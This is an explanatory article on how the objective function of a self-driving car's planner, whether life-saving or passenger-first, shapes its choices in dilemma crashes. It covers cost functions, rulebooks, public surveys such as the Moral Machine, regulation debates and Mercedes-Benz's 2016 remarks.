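# Saving the most lives or protecting the passenger: how the objective of an autonomous vehicle shapes what it does in a crash

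## How a self-driving car chooses between manoeuvres

An autonomous vehicle, or self-driving car, is a road vehicle in which software steers, brakes and accelerates in place of a human driver. The software generates many possible movements for the next few seconds, scores each one and carries out the movement with the best score. The formula that produces the scores is the objective function. Engineers write it, or train a system that stands in for it, long before any emergency. In doing so they set how much danger to a passenger weighs relative to danger to a pedestrian, and how much either weighs relative to reaching the destination.

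Most of the time one movement is safe for everybody, and nobody notices those proportions. People notice them in a dilemma crash, where every available action will probably harm someone and the actions harm different people. A vehicle built to save the most lives may then hurt its own passenger, while one built to protect its passenger may hurt people outside it who would otherwise have been safe. Researchers, carmakers and lawmakers have argued since the mid-2010s about which of these vehicles should be on the road.

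### From sensing to steering

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) divides the work of a self-driving car into sensing, planning and acting. The paper was written at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems.

A self-driving car senses its surroundings with cameras, radar and, on many vehicles, laser scanners. Perception software turns their signals into a list of objects, such as a cyclist moving at a certain speed or a van standing still. Prediction software then estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, often as several possible futures with a probability for each. Errors can enter at every stage. *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues, 2021) lists noisy sensors, limited range, hidden areas, objects that the software misidentifies or puts in the wrong place, and the unknown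 intentions of other people on the road. A path close to a hidden area therefore has a slightly higher probability of collision than a path through open road, even when the sensors detect nobody there.

The planner is the software that generates possible trajectories, scores them and picks one. A trajectory is a path together with the speed at each point on it, so braking hard and braking gently along the same line are two different trajectories. The planner in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), for example, combines three rates of acceleration with five rates of turning, which makes 15 options at each half-second step. A two-second plan has four steps, and the planner fixes the first to leave time for the calculation, so there are 15 × 15 × 15, or 3,375, candidates. Scoring one takes about a thousandth of a second, and an 18-core computer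 that scores many at once finds the best in under a quarter of a second.

A planner can only choose among the trajectories it generates. The hardest braking on that 2022 list is 2 metres per second squared, far short of an emergency stop, so the planner could not have chosen an emergency stop under any objective function, however protective of pedestrians.

For the score itself, *Optimizing Passenger Comfort in Cost Functions for Trajectory Planning* (2018) gives a general form. The score is a cost, and the planner looks for the trajectory with the lowest:

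J = Φ(start, end) + ∫ L(x(t), u(t), t) dt

Φ is a penalty that depends only on where and when the trajectory starts and ends, such as one for finishing in the wrong lane. L is a penalty that builds up along the way. It depends on the vehicle's state x (such as its position and speed) and on the control inputs u (steering, braking, acceleration), so a close pass or a harsh stop increases the total. The vehicle starts along the trajectory with the lowest total, then repeats the process with new sensor measurements several times a second.

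Some systems do not clearly separate these steps. The survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) reports that developers now also use machine learning, either as the planner itself or to help with prediction and tune the cost function. A learned planner still favours some movements over others, but an engineer may not be able to find that preference in any line of code.

### Two objectives

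Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. To compare a likely broken leg with an unlikely death, a designer has to measure both harms on one scale, and people disagree about what that scale should be. Counting only deaths avoids that problem and simplifies the calculation.

The life-saving objective is the rule of choosing the action with the fewest expected deaths, counting everyone equally. For a manoeuvre m, the planner adds up each person's probability of dying:

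D(m) = p₁(m) + p₂(m) + … + pₙ(m)

and picks the manoeuvre with the smallest total. The passenger is one term in the sum, like anybody else.

The passenger-first objective is to protect the people in the vehicle before anyone else. Under the absolute form, the car compares manoeuvres by the passenger's probability of dying, and takes other people's risk into account only when two manoeuvres are equally safe for the passenger. Under the milder form, the car multiplies the passenger's probability of dying by a weight greater than 1, then adds the result to everyone else's probabilities.

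Either objective would be hard to apply exactly. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that the software cannot detect how many people are in another vehicle, where they sit, or whether they are wearing seat belts. It can use the type of road user, an estimated mass, the difference in speed and the angle of impact. In practice, minimising expected deaths would come close to choosing the least violent impact, with some allowance for whether the person is inside a vehicle.

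### Weights, rankings and limits

A planner always has goals besides safety. *Design Space of Behaviour Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes the task as finding a trajectory that meets requirements for safety, comfort, progress and energy efficiency together. An engineer has to decide what the planner does when these requirements conflict.

The commonest device is a weighted sum. Each goal gets a cost c and a weight w, the number that sets how much it counts against the others:

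J(m) = w₁c₁(m) + w₂c₂(m) + … + wₙcₙ(m)

The weights determine how large a gain on one goal is needed to offset a loss on another. Whatever weights the engineer chooses, a large enough gain on a minor goal can outweigh a small loss on a major one, so the car will accept slightly more danger if it saves enough time.

A strict priority order rules that out. It ranks the goals, and a lower goal counts only between actions that are equal on every higher goal. Manoeuvre m beats manoeuvre n if

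c₁(m) < c₁(n), or c₁(m) = c₁(n) and c₂(m) < c₂(n), and so on down the list.

No amount of comfort can now buy any danger at all. The price is that exact ties hardly ever occur between quantities such as risk, so the goals lower down may never come into play. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, repairs this with a threshold γ for each goal, and replaces the risk by the amount above the threshold:

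c(m) = max{risk(m) − γ, 0}

All manoeuvres under the threshold then tie at zero, and the next goal decides between them.

The third device, a constraint, removes some actions from the choice, however well they score:

choose m to minimise J(m), subject to g(m) ≤ L

where g measures whatever the designer wants to limit and L is the limit. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes this as the common approach to motion planning: find the cheapest plan among those that violate no constraint. The trouble comes when every plan violates one. A planner that relied on constraints alone would then have nothing left to choose from, at the moment when the choice matters most.

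In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars, wrote each rule as a measure of how badly an outcome breaks it, instead of forbidding outcomes outright. The rule against hitting people, for example, can measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so the car still has a reason to brake when a collision is certain. A "rulebook" then ranks the rules, with human safety at the top and comfort and progress at the bottom.

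In one test, changing how the planner ranked its rules changed which vehicle the car hit in the same scene. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second when the planner received a false report of two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards it. With braking capped at 3.5 metres per second squared, the car needed almost 13 metres to stop, so it was bound to hit one of them. Under a single rule against collisions, which counted the speed at impact, the planner swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to brake. The engineers then split the rule in two, so that avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault took priority over avoiding collisions that somebody else caused. With legal blame now ranked above the force of the crash, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving on the wrong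 side of the road, at a higher speed.

The nuTonomy cars used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. They considered every ranking below human safety open to discussion, and thought that, after a public debate, regulators should settle the rankings that concern safety and liability.

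These methods are closely related. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) treats a weighted sum as a rulebook in which all rules have equal rank, and a strict priority order as one in which every rule has its own rank. Wongpiromsarn adds that a limit on the probability of a collision amounts to a two-level ranking, with safety above performance. A designer can therefore combine the methods, using weights to balance the minor goals and a ranking or a limit for the serious ones.

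### One emergency, three manoeuvres

In this example, a self-driving car is carrying one passenger when two pedestrians step into the road ahead, too close for the car to stop. One bystander is standing on the pavement. The planner compares three manoeuvres, and the table gives invented probabilities of each person dying for each manoeuvre.

| Manoeuvre | Each of the two pedestrians | Bystander | Passenger | Expected deaths |
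|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake in a straight line | 0.30 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| B: steer into a barrier | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C: swerve onto the pavement | 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

A life-saving car picks C because it has the fewest expected deaths, 0.30. An absolutely passenger-first car picks A, because 0.01 is the lowest number in the passenger's column. In this emergency, the life-saving car moves most of the danger to the bystander rather than sacrificing its passenger. The bystander is an uninvolved person, meaning someone who is in no danger unless the vehicle moves the danger to them.

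Now let the passenger count w times as much as anyone else. The scores become:

A: 0.60 + 0.01w

B: 0.40w

C: 0.25 + 0.05w

B has the lowest score while w is below about 0.71, which means the passenger counts for less than other people. C has the lowest score from there up to 8.75, and A does above that. Compared with C, braking straight (A) lowers the passenger's risk by 0.04 and raises the risk to others by 0.35, so the upper limit is 0.35 / 0.04 = 8.75. A manufacturer could give its passenger eight times the weight of anyone else, and the car would still choose the same manoeuvre as one designed to save the most lives. Predicting what a car will do therefore requires knowing how much extra weight it gives the passenger and what situation it is in, not just that it gives extra weight.

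A threshold can also remove the difference. Suppose the passenger-first car accepts any chance of up to 0.05 that its passenger dies. A and C then tie on its top goal, so it chooses between them by the risk to other people and swerves onto the pavement.

Forbidding the car to endanger uninvolved people changes more, because it rules out C. The car then chooses A over B once w exceeds about 1.54, so even a modest preference for the passenger sends it towards the pedestrians. The life-saving car, with w at 1, steers into the barrier. This protects the bystander but raises the passenger's chance of dying from 0.05 to 0.40 and expected deaths from 0.30 to 0.40.

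The result is also sensitive to errors in the estimates. If the bystander's chance of dying were 0.36 instead of 0.25, C would total 0.41 and the unconstrained life-saving car would choose the barrier. In a real crash, the software has a fraction of a second to estimate these risks and cannot detect who is behind a van, so it could easily be wrong by that much.

Some people doubt that a car would ever face such a choice. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (Davnall, 2019) argues that the physics of braking and tyre grip settles these cases, because a car that brakes in a straight line takes less risk than one that swerves. Some in the industry go further and hold that dilemma crashes do not happen. Geisslinger and colleagues reply that Davnall's argument fails when the obstacles are at different distances. If the barrier is further away than the pedestrians, braking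 in a straight line may no longer be best. Davnall's point is still a good reason to distrust examples in which a car can swerve at full speed with perfect control, and the invented numbers above depend on a fair amount of control.

The example is a form of what philosophers call the trolley problem. Philippa Foot introduced a version in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson later named it. In the best-known form, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one. The case isolates the questions of whether the number of lives should decide and whether killing someone is worse than letting others die. As a model of driving, it leaves a lot out. Geisslinger and colleagues note that its deaths are certain, that it offers two options where a car has a continuous range, and that it often omits how the danger arose,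 which may affect who should bear the risk. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, adds that a car never faces one isolated choice but makes a long sequence of decisions under uncertainty, each of which alters the next. Roff argues that what matters morally is how engineers rank or trade off the goals of the whole system.

### The car that never leaves the garage

Roff's point is hard to dispute if we take the life-saving objective literally. A car in its garage causes no expected deaths, while any trip causes at least a tiny fraction of one, so a car whose only goal is to minimise deaths will never drive. The passenger-first objective has the same defect, since the passenger is also safer in a stationary car.

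However well it is engineered, a car in the middle of a busy highway, with vehicles on every side, cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that this situation arises on every highway with more than two lanes, and that forbidding it "amounts to staying in the parking lot". A car that ranked safety strictly above travel would also stay parked, because it would consider travel only when choosing between equally safe options, and moving is never as safe as standing still.

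Every real system's objective includes travel as well as safety, so the system trades risk for travel at some rate. That rate may be expressed as a weight, a threshold or a limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the probability of a fatal accident in an hour of human driving at about one in a million. If a car with that record uses a weighted sum as its objective function and sets off on an ordinary trip, its weights must treat one death as no worse than the loss of a million hours of travel, or about 114 years. A car a thousand times safer, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think society will demand, would still set off if that figure were a thousand times higher.

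Unlike the choice between barrier and pavement, this rate affects every trip, most obviously through the choice of speed. Johannes Himmelreich observed in The Conversation that a car going faster than walking pace cannot be sure of avoiding a child who runs into the road at the last second. Nobody wants cars that slow. Planetizen's *Macabre Ethical Dilemmas* describes a car that bursts a tyre on a freeway and scrapes along a guardrail, with no choice of victim involved. At a lower speed, it would have kept control. Whoever sets the cruising speed decides in advance how much of that risk is acceptable.

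Following distance is another place where the rate hides. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues base their safety model on the duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure others, and they turn it into formulas. For a car driving behind another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

or zero if that comes out negative. Here v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ that of the front car, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is the most it might accelerate during that time, b is the least braking it will then apply, and B is the hardest braking it assumes of the car in front. The last assumption carries much of the weight. Take two cars at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), and invented values of 0.5 seconds for ρ and 2, 5 and 8 metres per second squared for a, b and B. The safe distance is about 41 metres. If B is infinite,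 so that the car in front might stop dead at any moment, the distance grows to about 80 metres. The larger gap covers more accidents, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that so defensive an assumption would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set such values.

A more cautious manoeuvre is not always safer. In an example by Wongpiromsarn, a car is driving at 15 metres per second towards a group of pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead, one of whom might step into the road. If the car keeps its speed, the chance of a collision is 0.001. If it slows gently, the chance rises to 0.01 because some pedestrians take this as an invitation to cross, though the impact would be at a lower speed. Braking hard to a standstill removes the danger but holds up traffic. Moving a metre sideways also removes it, but takes the car out of its lane.

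The goals are ranked the same way throughout, with pedestrians first, then lane-keeping, then traffic flow and comfort. The car's choice depends on how much risk its designers tolerate. If they accept a collision probability of 0.001, the car drives on as before. If they accept only a lower probability, it stops or moves over, depending on how far they let it stray from its lane. If they judge by the worst possible impact and set the limit between the two impact speeds, the car slows gently, despite the tenfold higher chance of a collision. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no trajectory is best under every standard. Moving over is harmless only while the other lane is empty. The example is based on an incident in Romania, in which a Tesla swerved into the opposite lane to avoid a person who had fallen onto the road, and collided with an oncoming car.

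## The surveys: people approve of life-saving cars but want to ride in passenger-first ones

Several groups of researchers have asked the public how much a passenger's life should weigh against a pedestrian's, because no calculation can settle the question. The best-known attempt is *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016), which reports six online surveys run between June and November 2015 with a total of 1,928 participants. All of them lived in the United States and were paid 25 cents each through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay. At the end, the researchers asked an easy question about the scene, such as how many pedestrians were on the road, and discarded the answers of anyone who got it wrong, typically about a tenth of the sample.

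Most of the survey questions posed a dilemma in which the car was certain to kill pedestrians if it stayed on course and its passenger if it swerved.

### What people approve of and what they would buy

In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants judged it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians (95% confidence interval 69% to 82%). Participants then rated the most moral way to program a car on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise the number of casualties), and the median answer was 85. When asked what manufacturers would actually do, they gave a median answer of 70, so they expected real cars to favour the passenger more than they thought was moral.

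The second survey, of 451 people, varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of lives saved and was strong from about five upwards. The 23% is not evidence against support for the life-saving objective, since one death is as bad as another under that objective. The rise in approval does affect how to read the 76%, however. If all the deaths are certain, a car that gives its passenger a weight of w will sacrifice that passenger for n pedestrians whenever n is greater than w. Someone who approves of the sacrifice for ten people has shown only that their w is below ten. The 76% could therefore include many people who would like a car to treat its passenger as worth four or five strangers, which is a mild form of passenger-first car.

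In the third survey, 259 participants imagined riding in the car alone, with a co-worker or with a family member. They rated the sacrifice as less moral when a relative was in the car, but the average rating stayed above the midpoint of the scale (95% confidence interval 54 to 66). The researchers then asked how likely participants were to buy each kind of car, on a scale of 1 to 100. The median was 50 for a car that would protect its passengers even if that killed 10 or 20 pedestrians, and 19 for a car that would minimise casualties and therefore kill the participant and the relative.

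The fourth survey suggests that people are reluctant to buy a car that would sacrifice its passenger because they could be that passenger. Its 267 participants divided 100 points among several algorithms three times, according to how moral each was, how comfortable they would be with it in other people's cars, and how likely they were to buy it. A car that swerved into one pedestrian to save ten scored well every time, so a general dislike of owning a machine that would deliberately kill someone is an unlikely explanation. A car that killed its own passenger to save ten got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for other people's cars, but 33 for the participant's own, which is lower but still far from a refusal.

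The last two surveys were about the law. In the fifth, 376 people considered a human driver or an algorithm that could make the sacrifice to save 1 or 10 pedestrians. They rated the sacrifice about equally moral whether a human or an algorithm made it, with a median of 70 out of 100. They were much less willing to have the law require it. Support for a legal requirement was higher for algorithms than for human drivers, but it stayed below the midpoint even for an algorithm that would save 10 people (95% confidence interval 33 to 46).

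In the sixth survey, 393 people rated their agreement that the government had a duty to require self-driving cars to minimise casualties. Agreement was again below the midpoint of the scale, even among those who imagined riding alone and dying to save ten pedestrians (95% confidence interval 36 to 48). Participants' median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it.

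It is not clear what the fall from 59 to 21 measures, but it seems more likely to reflect mostly a dislike of the self-sacrificing algorithm than a dislike of government compulsion. Participants may well have assumed that an unregulated car would protect them, and the family survey produced a similar gap, from 50 to 19, with no regulation in the question. *Driving on autopilot*, Science in the Classroom's annotated edition of the paper, describes both figures as being about a car with the self-sacrificing algorithm, which would make the whole gap a dislike of compulsion.

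Bonnefon and colleagues call the overall pattern a social dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if everyone cooperated, but each person is tempted to let others cooperate instead. They compare it to parents objecting to compulsory vaccination before school, which reduces what the parents see as a risk to their own child but increases the risk to other people's children.

Mechanical Turk workers are not a representative sample of Americans, though the researchers adjusted for age and sex because young men were the keenest on self-driving cars. A bigger limitation is that the surveys described deaths as certain, which a real planner hardly ever faces. Bonnefon and colleagues raise a harder case, in which a car can avoid a motorcycle by swerving into a wall, and its passenger is more likely to survive hitting the wall than the motorcyclist is to survive being hit. A car designed to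 save the most lives would have to swerve, and the surveys don't show how many people would buy a car that did.

### Judging from outside: the Moral Machine

The same three researchers also worked on the Moral Machine, a website that opened in 2016 and asks visitors to judge crashes involving self-driving cars. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports the results, based on 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

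Each screen shows two possible outcomes of one crash, and the visitor clicks on the one they prefer. In one example, the brakes have failed. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy riding in it. A session consists of 13 crashes. The scenarios vary nine factors: humans or pets, staying on course or swerving, passengers or pedestrians, more lives or fewer, men or women, young or old, legal crossing or jaywalking, fit or less fit, and high or low social status.

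A single answer shows little about which factor drove the choice, because the two outcomes usually differ in several ways at once. The researchers therefore used conjoint analysis, a statistical method that estimates the influence of each factor separately from many such choices. For passengers and pedestrians, it gives the probability that visitors spare the pedestrians minus the probability that they spare the passengers, averaged over all the other factors. A result of 0 would mean that this factor made no difference.

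*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists the estimated preferences as 0.58 for saving humans over pets, 0.51 for saving more lives and 0.49 for saving the young. The preference for pedestrians over passengers was only 0.1, equivalent to visitors sparing the pedestrians 55% of the time and the passengers 45%. The preference for staying on course was 0.06. Awad and colleagues sorted countries into Western, Eastern and Southern groups, which differed on many factors, but the slight preference for pedestrians was about the same in all three.

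As onlookers, people care a great deal about how many die and very little about who is inside the car, and their slight preference is against the passenger. This fits the approval of life-saving cars that Bonnefon and colleagues found, and it removes one doubt about that finding. In most of their scenarios, staying on course also saved the passenger, so a dislike of swerving could look like a wish to protect passengers. The Moral Machine varies the two separately. But its visitors were judging other people's crashes, not choosing a car to buy, so their answers don't show which car they would want for themselves.

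The visitors also chose to take part, and a sample of millions does not correct for that self-selection. Awad and colleagues point out that the variation between countries matches known cultural and economic differences, which is some evidence that the answers are more than noise.

Some critics doubt the survey answers should count even if they are accurate. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, observed in Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* that the public suggests some unethical actions, such as putting dogs before criminals. The philosopher John Harris compared the project to polling people on whether they would like the world to be flat. Paulo and colleagues answer that democracies make law out of majority preferences all the time, within the limits of constitutional rights, and that research has not found philosophers' moral intuitions to be more reliable than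 anyone else's. Awad and colleagues do not think public preferences should necessarily decide the matter, but they expect people to refuse to buy or tolerate cars whose rules they find unacceptable.

### When people can answer "treat them equally"

Visitors to the Moral Machine cannot answer that a difference between two people should not matter. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that this had produced preferences people did not really hold. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain about one factor at a time. About half had to choose whom the car should kill, while the others could also answer that the car should treat both groups' lives equally. In a second survey, of 843 Americans, the extra answer was instead that the car should decide whom to kill and save without considering the difference.

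| Difference between the groups | Forced choice | With "treat equally" | With "decide without considering" |
|---|---|---|---|
| More people or fewer | 99.6% save more | 60.0% save more, 39.7% equal | 81.6% save more, 17.9% equal |
| Children or elderly people | 96.1% save children | 22.2% save children, 77.3% equal | 38.8% save children, 61.1% equal |
| Women or men | 87.7% save women | 97.9% equal | 92.6% equal |

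In the first survey, equal treatment was the most popular answer on every factor except the number of people. One of those factors was passengers against pedestrians, where most people who had the option did not want the car to favour either side outright. Together, the answers on number of people and on passengers against pedestrians come close to the life-saving objective.

In a reply printed with Bigman and Gray's comment, the Moral Machine team objected that "treat equally" was the only option that did not mention killing, and that the same policy would sound much worse if described as killing children and the elderly indiscriminately. The table suggests that they were partly right, since support for treating children and elderly people equally fell by 16 percentage points under the blunter wording, though a majority still favored it.

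The team also had unpublished data. After their 13 decisions, some visitors saw a slider for each factor, set to an estimate of their preference, which they could adjust. Among the 585,531 who moved at least one slider, the most common setting for passengers against pedestrians was the midpoint, which gave both equal weight, while the settings for the number of lives leaned heavily towards saving more. Paulo and colleagues suspect that some people were reluctant to contradict the choices they had just made. That could explain why strong preferences stayed strong, but it hardly explains why so many people chose the midpoint for passengers and pedestrians.

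The 81.6% figure has caused a dispute. In a 2025 book on moral dilemmas and self-driving cars, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair used it as evidence that people want to protect the larger group. In *Enter Technico*, Hölzer (2025), who argues that cars should brake by default, objected that the book seemed to have reversed the numbers. Bigman and Gray's supplementary table does show 81.6% preferring equal treatment and 17.9% preferring to save more lives, but the table is wrong. Paulo and colleagues had already reported in a note to their chapter that Bigman confirmed the mistake to them.

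The other results support the correction. The blunter wording made equal treatment less popular in choices between children and elderly people, and between women and men, so a jump from 39.7% to 81.6% in choices about the number of lives would be very strange. Bigman and Gray also wrote that the only substantial change between the two surveys concerned people who break the law, and they are very unlikely to have missed a reversal on the number of lives.

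A car that treats people equally still needs a way of choosing between them. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) replaced the vague option of treating people equally with specific rules: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. The 102 participants, surveyed in November 2023, picked the impartial rule 68% of the time. They picked it 76% of the time when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant choosing at random, and 61% when it meant alternating.

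None of these questions involved a choice between passengers and pedestrians. If the preference for staying on course carried over to that choice, it would often favour the passenger, because in the typical dilemma crash the pedestrians are in front of the car and the barrier is to one side. A rule to stay on course could therefore protect passengers nearly every time, even though its wording is impartial.

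### Could a life-saving rule cost lives?

Bonnefon and colleagues concluded from their results that if a government required life-saving cars and people put off buying self-driving cars as a result, the delay might cause more deaths than the rule prevented.

A simple model shows how this could happen. Let N be the number of road deaths a year without self-driving cars, u the share of traffic that they make up, and r the fraction by which they cut deaths. Then, roughly,

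deaths = N(1 − ur)

In an invented example with N at 1,000, passenger-first cars cut deaths by 80% and reach 50% of traffic, which leaves 600 deaths a year. Life-saving cars cut deaths by 82% but reach only 40% of traffic, which leaves 672. The rule therefore results in 72 more deaths a year, even though each life-saving car prevents more deaths than a passenger-first one. Life-saving cars would have to reach 48.8% of traffic (0.50 × 0.80 / 0.82) to prevent as many deaths as passenger-first cars.

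The margin is thin because the model assumes that dilemma crashes are rare, so nearly all the benefit of either car comes from ordinary good driving. Kurt Gray similarly predicted in Science News in 2016 that accidents would decline even if every driverless car protected its passengers, because such cars would not speed, text or drive drunk. If the choice of objective mattered more, so that life-saving cars cut deaths by 95%, the break-even point would drop to about 42%.

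The loss may also be temporary. Once life-saving cars reached 50% of traffic, there would be 590 deaths a year, ten fewer than with passenger-first cars. Each year spent at 40% would add 72 deaths, which would take a little over seven years at equal uptake to offset.

The outcome therefore depends on how many people the rule would put off. In the survey on regulation, the median likelihood of buying fell from 59 to 21. If uptake fell in the same proportion, life-saving cars would reach only about 18% of traffic, and deaths would rise to about 854.

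There are good reasons not to use the survey to predict what people will buy. A score of 59 on its scale is not a 59% chance of a purchase. The participants had just read about a crash in which the car killed them, in some versions with their child beside them. Someone choosing a car also thinks about its price and the drive to work. Nobody could buy a fully self-driving car in 2015, so there were no real purchases to compare with the answers. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the gap reflected opinion on a very new public issue and might not last.

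The argument also assumes that the person at risk buys the car. A robotaxi company buys its own cars, decides how they are programmed and sells single trips. Its riders can compare fares and waiting times, but they probably don't know what the car would do in a dilemma crash. They might find out if a robotaxi ever sacrificed a rider, and Bonnefon and colleagues expected such rare cases to get far more public attention than their numbers justify. Still, asking people about buying a car is a poor way to predict how taxi passengers would react. The adoption argument's arithmetic is right, but there is little evidence so far on how much a life-saving rule would reduce uptake.

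### Who should set the objective

Bonnefon and colleagues name three groups that could decide: the people who buy the cars, the manufacturers and the government.

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* (2017), argue for one compulsory setting that minimises harm to everybody. They expect that letting owners choose would create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does best by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if all had cooperated.

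To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a person's yearly risk of dying in a dilemma crash has two parts. Riding in their own car adds 2 chances in a million if that car is life-saving and 1 if it is passenger-first. Other people's cars, which might hit them on foot or in another vehicle, add 2 chances in a million if those cars are life-saving and 5 if they are passenger-first. The table gives the person's total risk.

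| | Everyone else has life-saving cars | Everyone else has passenger-first cars |
|---|---|---|
| This person has a life-saving car | 4 | 7 |
| This person has a passenger-first car | 3 | 6 |

Switching to a passenger-first car lowers this person's risk by 1 in either column, but if everybody switches, everybody's risk rises from 4 to 6. Someone who thinks only of their own safety therefore has a reason to vote for a law banning passenger-first cars, even though they would buy one if it were legal.

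This works because everyone is sometimes a pedestrian or otherwise in the way of somebody else's car. It is a good reply to the complaint that a life-saving car fails its owner, but it applies to some owners more than others. With these numbers, someone with less than a third of the average exposure to other people's cars is safer if all cars are passenger-first. At the other extreme, people who never ride in a car gain nothing from a passenger-first rule, and it raises their risk from 2 to 5.

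Survey questions often give respondents only the passenger's perspective. In one scenario from *Perspective-taking accessibility informs prosocial judgments in sacrificial scenarios* (Martin, Kusev and colleagues, 2025), the respondent is alone in the car when ten pedestrians appear in its path. Martin, Kusev and colleagues contrast such partial views with fuller ones and conclude that the perspectives available to people affect their judgments. If so, part of the gap between approving of life-saving cars and buying them may come from how researchers frame the question.

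In *The Ethical Knob* (2017), Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor would leave the choice to the person in the car. Their knob can be set to altruistic, which favours other people, impartial, or egoistic, which favours the passenger. In an objective function, these settings would make the passenger's weight w less than 1, equal to 1 or greater than 1, respectively.

Their case is partly legal. The law in many countries is lenient towards people who harm someone else to save their own lives in an emergency. A manufacturer that decides in advance whom its cars will sacrifice cannot easily claim the same leniency, because it is in no danger. With a knob, the passenger, whose life is at stake, makes the decision. The parallel is imperfect, though, because the passenger sets the knob calmly, perhaps months before any emergency. Bonnefon and colleagues left open whether a buyer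 who knowingly chose one version of the algorithm would be to blame for what it did.

The surveys suggest that many people would set the knob to favour themselves, as Gogoll and Müller fear. How much harm this would do depends on the crash, since a wide range of settings led to the same manoeuvre in the earlier example with the barrier and the pavement. A government could avoid the prisoner's dilemma by making one setting compulsory, but it would have to impose that setting on voters who, in the same surveys, approve of the sacrifice but oppose making it law. If there is neither a law nor a knob, manufacturers make the choice, and they have to sell their cars to the people who will ride in them.

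## Mercedes-Benz in 2016 and the case for putting passengers first

In October 2016, Mercedes-Benz appeared to announce that its self-driving cars would put passengers first. At the Paris Motor Show, Christoph von Hugo, who managed driver assistance and active safety at the company, said that if a car could be sure of preventing only one death, it should "save the one in the car". Taylor (2016) published the interview on 5 October in *Save the driver, says Benz* and presented it as Mercedes's answer to the choice between one passenger and ten pedestrians.

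Car and Driver ran a version on 7 October, according to Motor Authority, and NHPR (2016), a public radio station in New Hampshire, carried a national report on 13 October. Brown wrote in *Mercedes's Self-Driving Cars Will Kill Pedestrians Over Drivers* that a manager had confirmed the policy. These reports probably all come from one interview, so their number is weak evidence of what von Hugo said. NHPR names Taylor as the author of the Car and Driver story too, and Auto Express' *Mercedes autonomous cars will protect occupants before pedestrians* has nearly the same quotations.

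By 20 October Daimler, then the parent company of Mercedes-Benz, had withdrawn the remarks. Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* reproduces the company's statement. Daimler said that neither programmers nor automated systems have the right to weigh the value of human lives, and that it had never made a decision in favour of vehicle occupants. Its legal reason was that German law does not permit choosing one person over another, and it said other countries have similar laws. It also complained that the press had misquoted von Hugo and left out some of his words. Car and Driver told Jalopnik it had not heard of any error.

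The quotations support a narrower rule than the one in the headlines. Von Hugo's rule, as quoted, applies when the only thing the car knows for sure is that it can prevent one death. It does not cover a car that is equally sure it can save ten pedestrians. The broader claim that a Mercedes would always favour its passengers appears only in the journalists' words, so the quotations could be accurate even if he did not mean the policy in the headlines.

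Daimler promised to avoid dilemma crashes and to give all road users the highest possible level of safety, but its position doesn't cover what a car should do when avoidance fails. If the car simply brakes in its lane, it will usually favour the passenger, like the stay-on-course rule in the surveys.

Von Hugo expected such crashes to become rare, and told Taylor that 99% of the engineering work went into preventing them. Ten years later, *Riding Along with Mercedes and its in-city driver assistance system* (Baldwin, 2026) described a ride with him through San Francisco in an electric Mercedes. When a pedestrian seemed about to step into the road, the car moved over slightly. Mercedes calls the system a co-driver, not autonomous driving, but this movement is the kind of small, early precaution von Hugo had in mind.

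### When uncertainty favours the passenger

Von Hugo also argued in the interview that a car could sacrifice its passenger to save people outside, but "you don't know what happens to them after that", so it should save the person who can definitely be saved. Daimler's denial does not refute this argument. Morris (2016), in *Mercedes-Benz’s Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*, found it more broadly compelling than the commercial motive that people prefer to buy cars that protect them.

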